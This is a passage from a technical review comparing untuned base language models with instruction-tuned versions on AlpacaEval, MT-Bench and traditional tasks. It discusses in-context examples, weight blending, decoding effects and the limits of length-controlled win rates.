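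The choice of examples matters even more. With URIAL's three examples instead of SkillMix's, Mistral won 8.2% of the time and Llama 7.3%. That closes only 57% of the gap for Mistral and about 40% for Llama. Lin and colleagues concluded that URIAL could match or surpass official tuning on strong base models, but the results for these two models at equal length don't support that.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the success of SkillMix to its quality, and a lower-quality collection did worse in their other tests. But GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's judge, wrote the SkillMix examples, so imitating its style may have raised the models' scores.

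### A large gap in answers, a small one in knowledge

A tuned model can have a much higher length-controlled win rate than an untuned one without having more knowledge. Hayase and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B Instruct, a tuned model with only about a billion parameters. It won 33.5% of its comparisons with AlpacaEval's baseline, while the untuned Llama 3.1 8B won 0.88%. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the untuned Llama got 55.3% right and the small tuned model 51.9%, a difference within the margin of error. The maths prompt included five worked examples, which showed the untuned model what an answer should look like.

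İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, found the same thing in a wider range of models by blending base and instruct versions. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and the blend is

blended weights = base weights + λ × (instruct weights − base weights)

The blend is the base model at λ = 0 and the official instruct model at λ = 1. They tested 18 pairs of base and instruct models on 21 traditional language tasks, such as answering trivia questions and classifying headlines, with examples in the prompt. The two versions usually had similar scores. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 68.5 before tuning and 66.6 after it. The best blend always had λ below 1.

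On AlpacaEval, by contrast, the length-controlled win rate was usually highest with full tuning. The blend that did best on the traditional tasks scored lower, by between 0.9 points (Llama 3.3 70B) and 16.6 points (Llama 2 70B). For many of the larger models, the win rate levelled off well before λ reached 1, so partial tuning gave nearly all of the benefit. İrsoy and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, so their win rates aren't directly comparable with the others here.

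### Why MT-Bench gives a different impression

Instruction tuning appears to make much less difference on MT-Bench's ten-point scale than on AlpacaEval. Zhao and colleagues' untuned Mistral scored 6.52 on the first question of each MT-Bench conversation, against 8.06 for the official instruct version. On AlpacaEval, the two models scored 2.9% and 17.1%.

The untuned model's good grade depends on decoding, the method used to pick each token from the model's probabilities. Zhao and colleagues always took the most likely token and penalized repetition, as Lin and colleagues had done. The untuned model did much worse when tokens were picked more randomly, but the instruct model did about equally well with every setting. Tuning seems to make unsuitable tokens so unlikely that even random sampling rarely picks them. The repetition penalty also has much the same effect as Hewitt and colleagues'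 third rule, so this "untuned" model already had some help.

Zhao and colleagues used the same decoding settings for both benchmarks, so decoding doesn't explain why the results disagree. The main reason is that MT-Bench grades each answer on its own, while AlpacaEval compares it with GPT-4 Turbo's. Suppose a judge would always give the untuned model's answers 6.5, the instruct model's 8 and GPT-4 Turbo's 9. The untuned model would get a respectable average on MT-Bench, but both it and the instruct model would lose every comparison on AlpacaEval. Real answers vary in quality, so both models win occasionally. The win rate counts only those wins, so an adequate answer adds almost nothing to it, even though the same answer would get most of the marks on MT-Bench.

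This is also why Hewitt and colleagues' percentages look so much higher than Zhao and colleagues'. Hewitt and colleagues used a lightly tuned model as the opponent, which an adequate answer can often beat.

MT-Bench doesn't correct for length either. A base model could score higher for writing a lot or lower for rambling, and Zhao and colleagues don't report the response lengths needed to tell which.

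### The second question in a conversation

MT-Bench's follow-up questions do test something that AlpacaEval leaves out, and there the models without tuning fall much further behind.

| Model | First question | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2, no examples | 6.52 | 5.68 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2, URIAL | 6.99 | 5.55 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 8.06 | 7.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | 6.25 | 5.17 |
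| Llama 3.1 8B, URIAL | 6.95 | 5.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 base model, URIAL | 7.96 | 5.04 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 8.96 | 9.03 |

The gap between first and follow-up questions is most striking for the GPT-4 base model, which OpenAI let Zhao and colleagues use for research. With URIAL, it scored only one point below the instruction-tuned GPT-4 on the first question but four points below on the follow-up. Every AlpacaEval instruction is a single request, so the length-controlled win rates in this section don't measure this difference.

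Some of the deficit comes from the prompt, because URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues added some, Llama's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. The best prompt they tried raised it to 6.71, still a point below the official model.

Models trained on the SkillMix examples handled follow-ups much better than models that saw them in the prompt, although those examples contain no follow-ups either. With URIAL in the prompt, Mistral's predictions differed from the untuned model's mainly in the first few tokens of an answer, but after training on only three examples, they differed throughout. This is evidence against the idea that tuning only sets the tone at the start of an answer and the base model determines the rest.

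One result does fit that idea well. When Zhao and colleagues gave Mistral a URIAL prompt with the three example answers but not their questions, it scored 6.94 on the first question, almost the same as with the full prompt. With the questions but not the answers, it scored 5.90, lower than with no examples. As in response tuning, examples of good answers helped about as much without their questions.

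The official models' advantage also varies by subject. Averaged over both questions, Llama 3.1 8B with URIAL scored 9.00 on the humanities, and the instruct version scored 9.80. On mathematics, the scores were 3.25 and 6.50. Longer or more polished answers are unlikely to explain a doubled score in mathematics.

URIAL beat the official version on the first question for two of the nine models that Zhao and colleagues compared, Llama 2 70B and the first version of Mistral 7B. Lin and colleagues had reported that URIAL beat official tuning on the same two models. URIAL lost with all the newer models. Lin and colleagues' result was therefore real, but it doesn't seem to extend to later base models and tuning methods.

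### The missing raw win rates

None of these studies shows how much of the difference between base and tuned models is due to length, because none reports the raw win rates needed to calculate the share that remains after controlling for length. Hewitt and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, Hayase and colleagues, and İrsoy and colleagues report only length-controlled win rates for their base models. Lin and colleagues report lengths but no length-controlled win rates. It is hard to find a study from 2025 or 2026 that reports both raw and length-controlled win rates for a base model and the assistant made from it.

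For Mistral 7B, only the base model's raw win rate is missing. *SimPO* reports a raw win rate of 14.7% and a length-controlled one of 17.1% for the instruct version, and Zhao and colleagues report a length-controlled 2.9% for the base model. If the base model's raw win rate were 2%, the gap in log-odds would shrink slightly under length control, with a surviving share of 90%, which would mean that length made tuning look better than it is. If it were 4%, the gap would grow, with a share of 136%, which would mean that length made tuning look worse than it is.

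You also can't assume which model will write more. In *AlpacaFarm*, the base model wrote more than three times as much as its instruction-tuned version. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2 7B with a plain prompt wrote a third less than Meta's chat model. The difference depends on the tuning and on when the program decides that the base model has finished. Huang and colleagues show a Llama 2 answer that didn't stop by itself, so the program cut it off at a marker. A different stopping rule would have changed the answer's length and possibly which model won.

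### Base models strain the regression

Answers that run on also cause problems for the correction. Suppose a base model gives a proper answer to half the instructions, at the same length as the baseline's, and wins 10% of those comparisons. On the other half it rambles until it reaches the limit, and wins 1%. Its raw win rate is 5.5%. Without the penalty on φ, the regression attributes the lower win rate on the rambling answers to their length and predicts a win rate of 10% at equal length. The penalty would reduce this error but not eliminate it. The model would still get some credit for answers it didn't manage to write, and the gap to the tuned model would look too small.

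If the model rambles on nearly every instruction, the result depends on extrapolation, as it does for other very wordy models.

Untuned models also win very few comparisons. A win rate of 3% is about 24 wins in 805 comparisons, and the regression has to estimate all three of the model's coefficients from those wins. An ordinary instruct model with a win rate of 17% has nearly six times as many. The length-controlled scores of untuned models are precise enough to show that these models nearly always lose to GPT-4 Turbo, but not to show whether one is twice as good as another.

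### When the base model has already seen instructions

All these comparisons assume that a base model has had no instruction tuning. This was reasonable for the models of 2020 but is now doubtful. Hewitt and colleagues note that developers increasingly include instruction data in pretraining. The web also now contains much text written by AI assistants, which a model can learn from even if its developer didn't intend it.

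*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) therefore treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model. It warns that more recent base models, such as Llama and Mistral, may have been trained on other models' outputs. Most of the experiments above use these more recent models.

Instruction data in pretraining could make light tuning look more powerful than it is. If a base model has already seen thousands of questions with helpful answers, three examples or three rules may only bring back what it learned from that data. The best check is the OLMo model that Hewitt and colleagues used, because its developers did not intentionally include any instruction data. Response tuning worked as well on OLMo as on Llama 2, and so did some of the narrow training. Instruction data therefore isn't necessary for these effects, although some assistant-like text may have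 got into OLMo's training by accident. Hewitt and colleagues didn't try their three rules on OLMo.

Newer base models may score higher before any instruction tuning. Wizwand lists the untuned Qwen3 8B, which Alibaba released in 2025, with a length-controlled win rate of 8.9%, about three times what Zhao and colleagues found for Mistral and Llama without examples. Instruction data in pretraining could explain the difference, but a better prompt or better training text could explain it just as easily. If developers are moving some instruction data into pretraining, the measured gap between base and instruct models will shrink even if the total effect of instruction data stays the same.
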